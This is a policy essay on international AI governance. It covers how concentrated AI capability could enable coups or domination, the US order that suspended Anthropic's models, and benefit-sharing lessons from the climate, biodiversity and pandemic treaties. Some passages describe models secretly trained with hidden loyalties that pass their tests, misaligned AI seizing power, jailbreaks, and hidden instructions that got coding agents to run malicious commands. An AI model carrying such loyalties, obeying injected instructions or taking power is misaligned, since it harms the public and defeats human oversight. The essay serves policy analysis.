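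There is a good case that states should already be having the discussion that the Advisory Body postponed. That does not yet justify creating an agency, because inspectors would need treaty obligations to enforce, and the United States, which voted against even an advisory panel, would have to accept those obligations.

Nobody has the job of starting that discussion, since the Panel may not make recommendations and the Dialogue takes no decisions. A government could ask the Panel to study whether the conditions have been met, as the Advisory Body suggested in 2024. The Panel says it is ready to take on new tasks from member states, but this question was not among the subjects it listed in July for future briefs, which ranged from child safety to financial markets.

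## Whether concentrated AI capability is itself a catastrophic risk

The Advisory Body's conditions for reconsidering an agency were AI that nobody can control, AI that nobody can trace, and superintelligence. None of them covers an AI system that does exactly what its owner wants. Yet there is an argument that such a system could also cause a catastrophe if it has very few owners:

1. A few companies and states hold most of the world's advanced AI capability.
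2. They can use it in ways that affect other people without those people's consent.
3. Some of these uses would be extremely harmful and hard to reverse.
4. So concentration belongs among the catastrophic risks, and is not only a matter of fairness.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI comes close to calling concentrated AI capability a catastrophic risk when it warns that concentration "could enable authoritarian capture". If concentration is such a risk, the small-group approach has a problem, because a club of AI powers could prevent all terrorist misuse of AI and still endanger everyone else. Frontier risk includes misuse, which would cover a president using AI to cancel an election.

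### How few hold it

The Panel's figures for 2025 leave little doubt about the first step.

| | United States | China | Rest of the world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power of the 500 largest known AI clusters | 75% | 15% | 10% |
| Notable AI models produced | 59 | 35 | 13 |

Private companies produced 91 per cent of the notable models. "Notable" is a wider category than "frontier", so there are probably fewer frontier developers than the table suggests. The compute figures cover only known clusters and show where each cluster is, but not who uses it.

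The supply chain is even more concentrated. ASML in the Netherlands makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, TSMC in Taiwan makes those chips, and the American company NVIDIA designs AI chips. Each has at least 80 per cent of the world market for what it does. The three largest suppliers have a combined share of over 60 per cent in each of the markets for fast memory, cloud computing and paid access to large models.

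The gap is unlikely to close soon. The Panel reports that capital spending by five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) rose from about $150 billion in 2023 to a projected $770 billion in 2026, around three times what the rest of the world spends. Developers also increasingly need a frontier model to build the next one, which helps the leading developers extend their lead.

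These are market shares, however, which are not the same as power. Several rival companies under two rival governments hold most of this capability, and they can obstruct each other. The rest of the argument depends on what a holder of this capability could do with it, and there are at least five separate possibilities.

### Seizing power without other people's help

Anyone who wants to seize a country by force normally needs thousands of soldiers, police officers and officials, and any of them can refuse. When hardliners attempted a coup in Moscow in August 1991, an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within days. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, argue that AI could remove this safeguard by doing the work for which plotters now need people. Their paper, published by the research organisation Forethought, describes three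 ways this could happen:

- A head of state replaces soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey him personally, whatever the law says.
- Someone inside an AI company secretly trains a model to serve him. The model passes its tests, the army and the ministries adopt it, and it may pass the hidden loyalty on to the models it helps to build.
- A few people keep the strongest models to themselves and use them to plan, hack or design weapons before anyone else can prepare a defence.

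The mechanism is plausible because it needs no new motive. People have always attempted coups, and AI would only have to reduce the number of accomplices they need. But the risk depends on which jobs states hand over to AI as well as on how capable the models are. Even a very capable model cannot arrest members of parliament while the police are still human. That leaves societies some time to decide which jobs to hand over and on what terms.

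Some relevant abilities are also less concentrated than the argument assumes. The Panel found that people can fine-tune even small open models to be as persuasive as frontier ones, so a would-be dictator could not monopolize AI propaganda.

A recent American dispute suggests how the check might work once AI replaces people. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare, and the Pentagon then designated the company a "supply-chain risk", according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). The dispute did not involve an attempted coup, but the company refused as a conscientious officer might, and the government penalised it. A government that depends on one supplier faces one possible refusal instead of thousands, and it can look for a more compliant supplier.

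People who fear losing control of AI also have reason to worry about coups. A reader of *AI-enabled coups* pointed out on the forum LessWrong that plotters would have to trust their AI to take power and could not easily use people to supervise it at the same time. A misaligned system could then take power for itself.

### Domination that lasts

A state or company could also dominate others without breaking any law. If one country's AI sped up its research enough, its economy and weapons could pull far ahead of everyone else's. Other countries would remain formally independent and keep their UN seats, but they could not refuse its terms.

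Powerful states have usually declined eventually, as rivals copied their methods and officials lost faith or changed sides. AI might weaken these checks on power. A leader who controls the chips can deny them to imitators, and AI systems that replace officials need not retire or defect. Workers might lose their leverage too. In one full-automation scenario that the Panel cites, output rises roughly tenfold while wages fall sharply, and labour's share of income drops from about 60 per cent towards zero once machines do more than about 80 per cent of tasks. Nearly all income would then go to the owners of AI, and workers would gain nothing by striking.

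That scenario is at one extreme. The most conservative estimates in the same report put AI's contribution to productivity at under 1 per cent over ten years. China's 35 notable models to America's 59 also suggest competition more than monopoly, and nuclear weapons still limit what either country can impose on the other. Lasting domination requires a lead that rivals cannot close, and nobody knows whether AI will produce one. Such domination counts as a catastrophic risk mainly because it would be so hard to undo.

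Hausenloy and colleagues proposed a single world laboratory, which would deliberately concentrate AI capability. Davidson and colleagues advise against centralising AI development unless it is necessary to reduce other risks, and want safeguards against a coup if governments centralise it anyway.

### Cutting off access

Withdrawal of access is the one mechanism with a recent large-scale example. On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop every foreign national from using its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, including foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company responded by switching both models off for everyone.

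Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company understood that someone had found a "jailbreak", a way around the model's safeguards, and considered it minor. It objected to recalling a product "deployed to hundreds of millions of people" over a minor jailbreak.

In late June, the government let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos again. Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) reports that the government lifted the controls on 30 June. Anthropic began restoring access the next day. The interruption had lasted 19 days.

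Washington kept its influence after it lifted the order. Stanciuc (2026), in *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit*, describes it deciding which NATO allies could use the models most capable of cyberattacks. Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier*, reports that the administration had taken over the choice of who gets new models from the companies. According to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a White House official denied giving approvals for private releases. By October the government had not published its framework for AI models. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, found it unclear whether the rules allow companies to share models with foreign governments.

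The June order was not coercion, because the United States demanded nothing of the countries that lost access. It seems to have been worried about hackers, and the order cut off Americans too. The episode is good evidence that Washington can withdraw a frontier model from the whole world in an evening, but not that it has used this power to extract concessions. The power can still influence a government that depends on the model, because ministers will be more reluctant to offend whoever controls access to it. Fudan University, in an undated analysis, sees the United States moving towards a global licensing system centred on Washington. A university in Shanghai is hardly a neutral observer, but American experts were worried too. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War—to Itself* argues that the restrictions harmed American cybersecurity and urges the government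 to keep its allies' support.

China is also preparing export controls. On 16 October 2026, two ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the country's list of prohibited and restricted exports. According to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), the bans would cover the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, and of AI agents that serve defence, core government work or key information infrastructure. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) describes the revision as routine and not directed at any country.

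The American order stopped a service, while the Chinese draft mainly restricts the transfer of technology and leaves some digital services alone, as EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026) explains. For a country that wants independence, access to a Chinese service is less useful than the technology itself, since China could still withdraw the service later. Open-weight models soften the draft's effect because technology already public through open-source releases would be exempt, according to an October report by AsiaOne.

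Losing a model for 19 days is disruptive but reversible, so withdrawal is not yet a catastrophic risk in its own right. It could become one if hospitals, payment systems and power grids ran on a foreign model with no substitute. In *AI's biggest risk is becoming a geopolitical dependency*, Haefner (2026) complains that many executives choose a model without asking who ultimately controls it. Such a dependence could build up this way without anyone planning it.

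### Racing between rivals

Suppose two companies could each spend three more months testing a new model. Both might prefer that they both do so. But if each fears that the other will release first and take the customers, both will cut the tests short. Governments can reason the same way about each other. The Panel thinks rapid international action on shared standards could prevent this race to the bottom.

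The June dispute shows how a race can affect judgements about safety. Anthropic defended Fable partly by arguing that its safeguards brought its risks down to those of models already in use, and that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had the abilities shown in the reported jailbreak. That is a fair defence of one product, but if every company uses it, risk can drift upwards across the industry without any company's product being riskier than its competitors'.

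The danger of racing is a weak argument against concentrating AI capability, because a monopolist has nobody to race, and a thousand equal competitors might race harder than two. Concentration makes a race worse mainly by making winning more valuable, since whoever comes second will depend on the winner. Someone who feared only racing might want more concentration, in one laboratory or under one agreement between the United States and China, whereas someone who fears coups should want less.

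### One flaw in a shared system

When many organisations rely on the same product, one mistake can affect all of them at once. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and disrupted airlines and hospitals around the world. An AI model that wrote software or approved payments for thousands of organisations could cause a similar failure if it made the same wrong judgement everywhere, and that failure could be harder to notice.

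An attacker could also exploit the sameness, because a trick that works on one copy of an agent will usually work on the others. In tests the Panel cites, attackers hid instructions in the documents and code that widely used AI coding agents read, and got the agents to run malicious commands in up to 84 per cent of attempts.

The chip supply has similar weak points. A war or an earthquake in Taiwan could stop most production of the most advanced chips. Existing chips would keep working, so the immediate effect would be a shortage rather than a collapse. A model failure would spread faster but be easier to fix, provided people still had another way to do the work.

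### Would it be safer if more people had it?

Spreading AI capability more widely would reduce concentration, but it would also give more people the chance to misuse it. If each of *n* holders of this capability independently has a probability *p* of causing a disaster in a given year, the probability that at least one does so is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is one in a thousand, the yearly risk is about 0.5 per cent with five holders and about 63 per cent with 1,000.

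The numbers are invented, and real holders differ enormously. The formula also applies only to harm that one holder can do alone, whatever the others do, such as releasing a pathogen. Domination, by contrast, requires a holder whom nobody can resist, so each additional capable rival makes it less likely. No single number of holders is therefore safest against both dangers. The safest number depends on the ability, particularly on whether other people who have it can use it to defend themselves.

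Finding flaws in software is a case where they can. In April 2026 AI developers gave selected technology and financial companies early access to new models so the companies could fix software before attackers found the same flaws. The Panel reports that the makers of the web browser Firefox fixed 20 to 30 security bugs a month in 2025 and 423 in April 2026. On CyberGym, a test in which an AI agent reproduces known flaws in real software, the best score rose from 22.6 to 83.1 per cent in a year.

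This is a strong argument for temporary concentration. A fix to Firefox protects everyone who installs the update, including people in countries that had no access to the model. But nobody on the list is checking the code of a bank in Lagos that runs its own in-house software. The bank would need access to the model, or help from someone who has it, before attackers get something similar. The delay is justified while defenders use it to fix their software, but it becomes harder to justify the longer some of them stay off the list.

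### What open weights change

The Panel compares four ways of releasing a model. Developers keep a closed model on their own computers. They release the weights of an open-weight model, and with an open-source model they also release other components, such as training data. A few projects develop the whole model in public.

| | Closed | Open-weight | Open-source | Open development |
|---|---|---|---|---|
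| What outsiders get | Nothing substantial | The trained parameters | Parameters and some of what is needed to reproduce them | The entire process |
| Outsiders' control | None | Medium | Medium to high | Maximum |
| Developer's ability to limit misuse | Maximum, "but currently insufficient" | Almost none | Almost none | Almost none |

Nearly all the loss of safety happens when the developer releases the parameters, because it can then no longer monitor the model or take it back. Publishing the training data as well gives outsiders more control and takes little from the developer, which has hardly any influence left. The scale is coarse, and some data is private or dangerous in itself, but a developer that has already released its parameters has a fairly weak safety reason to keep all its data secret. Open data would also help auditors check whether someone had trained a hidden loyalty into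 the model.

Closed models are safer than open ones, but not completely safe. Anthropic suspects that no company can currently make a model that resists every jailbreak, but a closed model's developer can at least detect an attack and block the account.

Open weights are a good defence against withdrawal of access, and they let a ministry keep its data in the country. The ministry would still need chips, electricity and staff, and the developer could decline to release the next version.

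Open weights do much less to reduce the risk of coups or domination. Someone with a downloaded model and a few chips can run a few copies, while a company with a huge data centre can run millions, and most of the computing power for AI is still in the United States. Open weights have a mixed effect on shared failures. Users can keep an old version when an update goes wrong, but thousands of products may inherit a flaw from the same base model, and nobody can recall them all.

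A sensible policy would depend on what a model can do. Safety tests before release could identify models that can break into a power grid, and only those would have to stay closed, while models that mainly translate or give crop advice could be open. The line is hard to draw because the skill that lets a general-purpose model repair code also lets it attack code.

### Spreading control over the technology

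Giving more people access to AI does not necessarily give them a say over it. Hundreds of millions of people could use Fable in June 2026, but they had no say in the decision to turn it off. Control could also be spread without giving anyone else a copy of the technology. A dangerous model could stay on one company's servers while several independent bodies had to approve its riskiest uses and outside inspectors checked the records.

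Supporters of inclusion-first governance usually call for UN membership and shared compute. People worried about coups are addressing a different danger, and mostly want checks inside the countries that build AI.

| Danger | Universal UN forum | Shared international compute | Checks inside the AI powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seizure of power | Little direct effect | Little | Large, if they work: divided authority, audits for hidden loyalties |
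| Lasting domination | Some, if the leading states accept limits | Some, if the pool is big enough to compete | Good against a company, weaker against a government acting abroad |
| Withdrawal of access | A political cost for the state that does it | Large, if users control the machines | Some: published rules, notice and appeals |
| Racing | Some, if the United States and China accept common standards | Little, and it could add another racer | Some, until leaders fear falling behind a foreign rival |
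| Shared failure | Faster warnings | Useful if it runs different models | Rules that require backups |

Shared compute looks most useful as protection against losing access. The Panel thinks that wider access to compute would make withdrawing it less effective as coercion, and that countries may have to form coalitions to afford AI development at all. But a shared pool would have to buy its chips through the same narrow supply chain, so an export ban could still stop it from growing. The ban could not easily switch off chips already installed, which makes domestic hardware safer than a subscription. The pool's location also matters, because the host government could cut off the other members just as Washington cut off Anthropic's customers.

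Domestic checks could help foreigners even if they weren't designed to. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wants it to use a transparent process set out in law. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets for* (2026) warns that, until Congress acts, American developers' main products can be suspended with little warning. A law that required reasons and notice would protect foreign users, such as a hospital in Nairobi, as well as American companies.

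To prevent a seizure of power, Davidson and colleagues want developers to train models to refuse to help with coups, test them for secret loyalties, and give several independent groups access to the strongest systems. They also want governments to set clear rules for AI in the armed forces. Only a few governments and companies can do most of this, and a seat at the UN gives other countries no vote on it. The Global Dialogue's mandate excludes military uses, so it could discuss secret loyalties in the AI that runs a tax office or a police force, but not in an army's AI.

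## What climate, biodiversity and pandemic treaties show about sharing benefits

Shared compute costs money, and so does most of what the G77 asks for. Governments have argued for more than thirty years about who should pay for similar measures in other fields. Under what diplomats call benefit-sharing, those who profit from a resource or technology pass part of the gain to others. Climate, biodiversity and pandemic treaties each include a version of this. The money raised ranges from more than $100 billion in a single year to about $7,000 in total.

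### Climate: paying for past emissions

In the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC) of 1992, states accepted "common but differentiated responsibilities and respective capabilities". Every state must help protect the climate, but rich states must do more, because they produced most past emissions and have more money and technology. The Convention lists the countries that must help others pay. This list is roughly the OECD's membership in 1992, so it leaves out China, South Korea and the Gulf states.

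The duty to pay is binding, but the Convention sets no amount. Governments later set amounts as political goals. In Copenhagen in 2009, developed countries promised to mobilise $100 billion a year by 2020. By the OECD's count they reached $83 billion in 2020 and $116 billion in 2022, so they met the goal two years late. The OECD counted loans at face value, and these made up roughly two-thirds of the public money. Recipient countries have to repay these loans, so the real transfer was a good deal smaller than the total.

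Countries set the next goal at the Baku conference in November 2024, after what Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary of the 2024 Baku Climate Change Conference* (2024) calls "two difficult weeks of negotiations". Developed countries agreed to take the lead in mobilising at least $300 billion a year by 2035. Developing countries had wanted far more. The UNFCCC decisions of that year put the costed needs of 98 countries at $455 billion to $584 billion a year up to 2030, and more than half of the needs in countries' climate plans had no cost attached. Even if donors meet the new goal on time, five years after those plans end, $300 billion a year would cover between half and two-thirds of the costed needs.

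Some of the money goes through the Green Climate Fund, which governments set up in 2010. By late 2025 the Fund had approved about $19 billion for projects. The United States pledged $3 billion in 2014 and paid $2 billion of it. In 2025 the United States cancelled the $4 billion still outstanding from that pledge and a later one, and in January 2026 it left the Fund.

A newer fund pays for "loss and damage", the harm that climate change has already done. Rich countries agreed to it in 2022 only with wording that ruled out liability and compensation. It is the climate fund closest to paying a debt for past harm, but it is much smaller than the older fund. By late 2025 rich countries had pledged less than $800 million, and the fund's first call for projects offered $250 million.

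Climate treaties have moved far more money than the biodiversity and pandemic treaties. The $100 billion goal specified a sum, a date and the countries responsible, so everyone could see that those countries were late. Many donors also had their own interest in paying, since cutting emissions in India slows warming in Germany too.

### Biodiversity: paying for genetic material

Biodiversity payments are based on ownership rather than past harm. Under the Convention on Biological Diversity, also from 1992, each state has sovereign rights over its genetic resources (the useful genetic material in its plants, animals and microbes). The Nagoya Protocol, adopted in 2010 and in force since 2014, set out a procedure for exercising those rights. Before studying a plant, a company needs consent from the source country's government and a contract on what it will give in return, such as royalties or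 a share in the research. The company's home country should check that it has both.

The procedure can work when buyers have no other source. Rooibos tea grows commercially only in one region of South Africa. Under a 2019 agreement, backed by South African law, the industry pays 1.5 per cent of the farm-gate price to Khoi and San communities, who first knew the plant's uses. The first payment, in 2022, was 12.2 million rand, or about $700,000.

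But a company often no longer needs the plant itself. Scientists read an organism's DNA and post the sequence in a free public database, where anyone can download it and copy the useful gene. Negotiators call these data digital sequence information. A single product may draw on thousands of sequences from dozens of countries, so a separate contract for each would be unworkable.

In November 2024, at the Convention's sixteenth conference (COP16) in Cali, Colombia, governments tried to solve this with a single fund. Companies that use sequence data, directly or indirectly, should pay the Cali Fund 1 per cent of profit or 0.1 per cent of revenue. Nobody has to trace a product to a particular sequence. The rule is meant for larger companies in certain industries, including pharmaceuticals, cosmetics and plant breeding. Mongabay's *We are walking a long path* (2024) gives the example of Moderna,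 which would have paid $30 million on $30 billion of Covid-19 vaccine sales. The example fits because Moderna designed that vaccine within days of Chinese scientists posting the virus's genome online.

AI companies may already owe contributions to the Cali Fund, because the industries that governments listed in Cali include AI services related to genetic data. *From global biodiversity commitments to local action*, a study of how much the Fund could raise, counts information technology companies among those that profit from such data. An AI developer that trains a model on gene sequences to design new enzymes would be hard to distinguish from a biotechnology company.

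### What the Cali Fund has collected

IDDRI, a think tank in Paris, called the Cali Fund "a promising success" soon after the conference, and the Fund's designers spoke of it raising perhaps $1 billion a year. The UN Multi-Partner Trust Fund Office's *The Cali Fund Consolidated Annual Financial Report 2025* (2026) shows that the only contribution by the end of 2025 was $1,000 from one company. After $7 in interest and a $10 administration fee, the Fund held $997.

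The Straits Times' *Why is landmark UN biodiversity fund nearly empty?* (2026) reports that the fund had received $7,085 from three companies by October 2026. That is less than four minutes' income at the hoped-for rate of $1 billion a year, and about a hundredth of the first rooibos payment.

The main reason is that payment is voluntary. The Fund's rules invite governments to adopt laws or policies that would encourage companies to pay, but Pakhi Das of the campaign group Plant-for-the-Planet told the AFP news agency that no country had such a law or was discussing one. Juliette Landry of IDDRI pointed out that a company may well ask why it should contribute when its competitors don't. In a statement that Scoop published after the Cali conference, the Climate Action Network complained that negotiators had praised private finance in some talks while blocking compulsory payments in others.

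Companies also want safeguards on how recipients spend the money, and they fear paying twice, since a country might demand a separate contract under its own law and ignore the Fund's certificate of payment. The drug industry's international federation says the mechanism overlaps with existing law and is based on a misunderstanding of how companies use the data. The fear of paying twice is reasonable, and governments could remove it. But large companies could have sent a token sum while they waited, and almost none did.

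The United States has many of the world's largest biotechnology companies, but it never ratified the Convention, so it has no vote on the Fund and no duty to support it.

Governments returned to the question at COP17 in Yerevan, Armenia, in October 2026. A letter in the COP17 Presidency's *Ministerial Consultation on the Item 11-Digital Sequence Information on Genetic Resources (DSI)* asked ministers whether companies should pay on all their revenue or could choose to pay only on products that use the data. The president's draft decision, the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Digital sequence information on genetic resources*, postponed that choice. It kept the rates "indicative", called for a study of charges on particular products and services, and set up a working group to report to the next conference in 2028.

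The draft also contained a formula for spending the money. Half would go to the governments of developing countries and economies in transition. Most of that half would be divided according to an index of each country's biodiversity, with smaller shares divided equally and by national income. The other half would go to indigenous peoples and local communities. Until the formula was final, the Fund could pay out only if it held $150 million, about 21,000 times what it had.

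Ordinary aid did better, but still fell short. Governments and other donors announced nearly $2 billion in new biodiversity funding at the same conference, according to the Secretariat of the Convention on Biological Diversity's *UN Biodiversity Conference charts Yerevan Pathway to accelerate global action for nature* (2026). But Carbon Brief's *COP17* (2026) reports that developed countries had missed their target of $20 billion a year by 2025. The most heated argument in Yerevan was over whether emerging economies should also pay. In the end, countries agreed that those willing to become donors could "signal interest" in confidence.

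### Pandemics: samples in return for vaccines

In 2007 Indonesia stopped sending samples of bird flu to the World Health Organization (WHO). An Australian company had developed a vaccine from an Indonesian strain of the virus, and Indonesia expected to be unable to afford it. Vaccine makers depend on the WHO's network of flu laboratories, so the refusal worried governments far from Indonesia, and four years of negotiation followed.

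Under the 2011 flu agreement, companies that use the network pay the WHO a total of about $28 million a year. The big vaccine makers have also signed contracts that reserve roughly a tenth of their future pandemic flu vaccine for the WHO to distribute. No flu pandemic has yet tested those contracts, but the companies do pay every year, and they need the network each year to update their seasonal vaccines as flu changes.

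After Covid-19, governments tried to extend the bargain to other diseases. The World Health Assembly adopted the WHO Pandemic Agreement, a binding treaty, on 20 May 2025. Under it, countries would quickly share samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens. In a pandemic, participating manufacturers would give the WHO access to 20 per cent of the vaccines, medicines and tests they make for the disease, at least half of it free and the rest at affordable prices.

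The WHO Pandemic Agreement is not yet in force. States cannot sign it until they have adopted its annex on pathogen access and benefit-sharing, which is unfinished, and 60 states must then ratify it. In May 2026 the World Health Assembly gave negotiators another year (Buder, *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement*, 2026). The September round ended without consensus, and some delegations saw no reason to hurry, according to Ramakrishnan's *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (2026). After another round in November, states again promised to finish by May 2027 (WHO, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*, 2026).

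The dispute is mainly about when a company becomes legally bound to share benefits. In December 2025, more than 80 states, many of them African, proposed standard contracts that would bind users from the moment they gained access. Nearly every regional bloc asked for contracts at the start of the September round (Cullinan, 2026, *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma*). The European Union and other industrialised countries reply that imposing full obligations from the earliest stage of research would slow science, burden small companies and drive users to other sources.

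Under the Africa Group's model, samples and data would stay in their country or region of origin. Before using them, a manufacturer would have to accept an access agreement there and sign a benefit-sharing contract with the WHO. The EU's model would connect existing laboratories and databases under common rules, with more flexible conditions of access. Both models include legally binding contracts, so the two sides are closer than their speeches suggest. Algeria, speaking for the Africa Group in November, said that nobody would trust "a system of access by design and benefit by convenience", as Cullinan reports in *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks* (2026).

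Developing countries are in a weaker position here than they were over flu. Love (2026), in *WHO PABS Annex Negotiations*, argues that conditions on access give them little reliable leverage, because samples and sequences reach companies by other routes and it may be impossible to prove which ones a company used. Pakistan's delegation replied that finding a sequence somewhere is not the same as timely, lawful and traceable access. That is more true of samples, which a laboratory has to receive in good condition, than of sequences, which a company only has to download once. Love suggests that governments instead impose the obligation to share benefits when they authorise a product for sale, since a manufacturer cannot avoid that step.

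### Who would owe what for AI

Developing countries and their supporters give several reasons why the AI industry should share its gains. Each has a different precedent.

| What the AI industry gained | Closest precedent | Who would pay | Who would receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| A head start over other countries | Climate finance | Governments of the leading AI countries | Governments of poorer countries |
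| Text, speech and images from around the world | Cali Fund | AI developers | Governments, or the communities whose data it is |
| Reports of failures and misuse | Pathogen sharing | Developers that use the reports | Countries that supply them |
| Minerals for hardware | Ordinary mining royalties | Mining companies and, through prices, their customers | Producing countries and mining areas |

The argument that countries with a head start owe more to others is weaker for AI than for climate. Every tonne of carbon that Britain emitted in the nineteenth century left less room for Kenya to emit safely today. Training a model in California doesn't prevent someone in Nairobi from training one later, although competition for chips and staff makes it more expensive. The second half of the climate principle, that those with more capability should do more, applies better to AI, but using it would revive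 the argument about who counts as rich. China is the second AI power but negotiates alongside the G77, so governments would have to name it as a payer or explain why they had not.

The Cali Fund is a much closer match for AI. Like drug companies, AI developers gathered material from all over the world, mostly from free public sources, and mixed it so thoroughly that nobody can trace a particular output to one contributor. A small charge on everyone who uses such material avoids the need to trace it. *'Where applicable'* (González Senosiain, 2026) connects the two subjects by treating data used by AI as part of the question of who should pay for genetic data.

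Dividing the money would be harder for AI than for biodiversity. Tropical countries tend to have the most biodiversity, so a formula that rewards biodiversity sends a lot of money to poor countries. But because so much training data is in English, a fund that paid people in proportion to the data they supplied would give Americans more than Nigerians. Governments could divide the money by need, which would be fairer to Nigeria, but a developer could then reasonably ask why it was paying for data at all. Governments could also favour neglected languages, but many of these are spoken in more than one country. Mali, Senegal and Guinea might each claim the money for Fula, and Fula speakers might not trust any of the three governments with it.

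The comparison with pathogens is about safety. If Kenya reported a new way to trick a model into helping with mobile money fraud, the report could help the model's developer protect users everywhere, much as a virus sample helps a vaccine maker. Kenya could ask for something in return, such as early access to the corrected model. No treaty provides for this, and a country that withheld such reports would leave its own people exposed.

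Mining countries already charge for their minerals, so minerals don't require a new theory of benefit sharing. A government that thinks it gets too little for its copper or cobalt can raise the royalty, whatever the buyer plans to make.

### What a Cali-style levy would raise

If governments applied the Cali Fund's rate of 0.1 per cent of revenue to a developer with $50 billion in annual revenue, the developer would owe $50 million. Under the fund's profit rule, the amount would also depend on the developer's costs.

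| Annual result on $50 billion of revenue | 0.1% of revenue | 1% of profit |
|---|---|---|
| $10 billion loss | $50 million | Nothing |
| $2.5 billion profit | $50 million | $25 million |
| $5 billion profit | $50 million | $50 million |
| $15 billion profit | $50 million | $150 million |

The two rates produce the same payment at a profit margin of 10 per cent. A company allowed to choose would use the profit rule below that margin and the revenue rule above it, so it would never pay more than $50 million and might pay nothing. This matters for AI because a developer can have tens of billions of dollars in revenue and still lose money while it builds data centres. A levy on revenue would be more reliable, but it would also charge a struggling company with no profit to share.

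If the developer passed the whole 0.1 per cent charge on to customers, a $20 monthly subscription would rise by two cents. Developers would have more reason to worry about the precedent, since governments could later ask for more.

The sum is also small compared with the $3 billion target Guterres has set for the proposed Global Fund for AI. One developer paying $50 million a year would take 60 years to provide that much, and there are far fewer than the 60 developers of that size needed to fill the fund in a single year.

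The total depends heavily on which revenue the levy covers. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together earned more than $1.6 trillion in 2025, so a levy of 0.1 per cent on all their revenue would raise over $1.6 billion a year and reach the target in less than two years. But it would also apply to sales unrelated to AI, such as Amazon's groceries. If governments charged only AI products, they would have to decide how much of Google's advertising income comes from AI, and Google would know far more about that than they would. A low rate on all revenue is less precise but much harder to avoid. Ministers in Yerevan faced the same choice over genetic data.

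These sums depend on companies paying. The experience of the Cali Fund suggests that, if payment were voluntary, a few small companies would contribute a little money and the largest would raise questions about the design. A compulsory levy would need a law wherever the payers do business, above all in the United States, which has been withdrawing from funds of this kind for much of the past two years.

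### What developing countries hold

The rooibos and flu agreements produced money because the payers needed something they could not easily get elsewhere and the suppliers could credibly refuse to provide it. Developing countries hold several things that AI companies want, but few of those things meet both conditions.

Withholding public data mostly fails, because developers have already copied it. A refusal by one organisation can achieve little. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, recorded hundreds of hours of Māori speech from volunteers and declined to give the recordings to technology companies. OpenAI still trained its Whisper speech-recognition model partly on Māori audio from the web.

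Data that nobody has put online, such as hospital records, farm surveys and recordings of little-written languages, is a better asset because someone still controls it. A government could adapt the Africa Group's pathogen model by keeping the data on local servers and letting developers train on it there under a contract. An African health ministry with good tuberculosis scans might get free use of the resulting diagnostic tool. It would probably not get much more, because a general-purpose developer can sell its main product without those scans.

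Minerals have given some countries leverage. Indonesia, which held a large share of the world's nickel, banned exports of raw nickel ore in 2020, and foreign companies, mostly Chinese, built smelters there. But chip makers use small quantities of most minerals, and data centres compete for copper with every other user of electricity. A mining country can bargain for processing plants and higher royalties, but it would struggle to use copper to bargain for access to a frontier model.

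Access to customers gives governments more leverage over AI developers than access to data. Love advised the pandemic negotiators to attach the obligation to sales, and this applies well to AI. A government does not have to prove that a developer used its citizens' data if it can charge the developer for doing business with them. Suppose the developer with $50 billion in revenue earned $10 billion of it in G77 countries. A levy of 0.5 per cent on those sales would raise $50 million, as much as the Cali rate would raise on its worldwide revenue, and would need no law in the United States. But large markets such as India and Brazil would collect most of the money, and Malawi would get hardly any unless the bigger countries agreed to share.

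The United States would probably also object. India dropped its 6 per cent tax on foreign companies' online advertising in 2025, while it was seeking a trade deal with the United States. Canada withdrew its digital services tax the same year, after Donald Trump broke off trade talks over it. If India and Canada gave way, a smaller country acting alone has little chance of resisting such pressure. The United States would find it harder to punish many G77 members for adopting a common rule, but each member would be tempted to accept a separate deal.

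Developing countries' most promising source of leverage may be their cooperation on AI safety. The ozone treaty shows how this can work. China and India at first stayed out of the 1987 Montreal Protocol, and rich countries knew that hundreds of millions of new refrigerators using the old chemicals would cancel out their own cuts. In 1990 they agreed to a fund, with donor contributions set by a fixed scale, to cover developing countries' costs of switching. China joined the protocol in 1991 and India in 1992. The fund has since provided more than $4 billion.

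AI could reach a similar point once dangerous abilities are cheap and the leading states need almost every government's help to contain misuse. Developing countries could ask for compute, training and access to safe models in return for their help, much as states accepted nuclear inspections in exchange for peaceful technology. Their threat to withhold help might not be fully believable, because misuse would harm them too. But rich countries paid China and India to help protect the ozone layer even though both countries also needed it.

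This kind of leverage would grow as AI spread, whereas leverage from public data has mostly disappeared. It would still depend on the US and Chinese governments caring enough about misuse abroad to pay for help in preventing it, and on developing countries offering something specific. In its 2026 statements to the UN, the G77 mostly presented technology and finance as necessary for development, and said much less about what its members would do in return.

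## Whether UN-led capacity-building works

Compute and training are worth bargaining for only if they leave a country better off. UN agencies have run AI capacity-building programmes for several years, and governments put capacity-building first when they chose themes for the Geneva Dialogue. Figures on the countries, courses and partners involved are easy to find, but evidence that the programmes changed what a government does is much harder to find, and evidence that they helped patients or pupils is harder still.

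### The programmes

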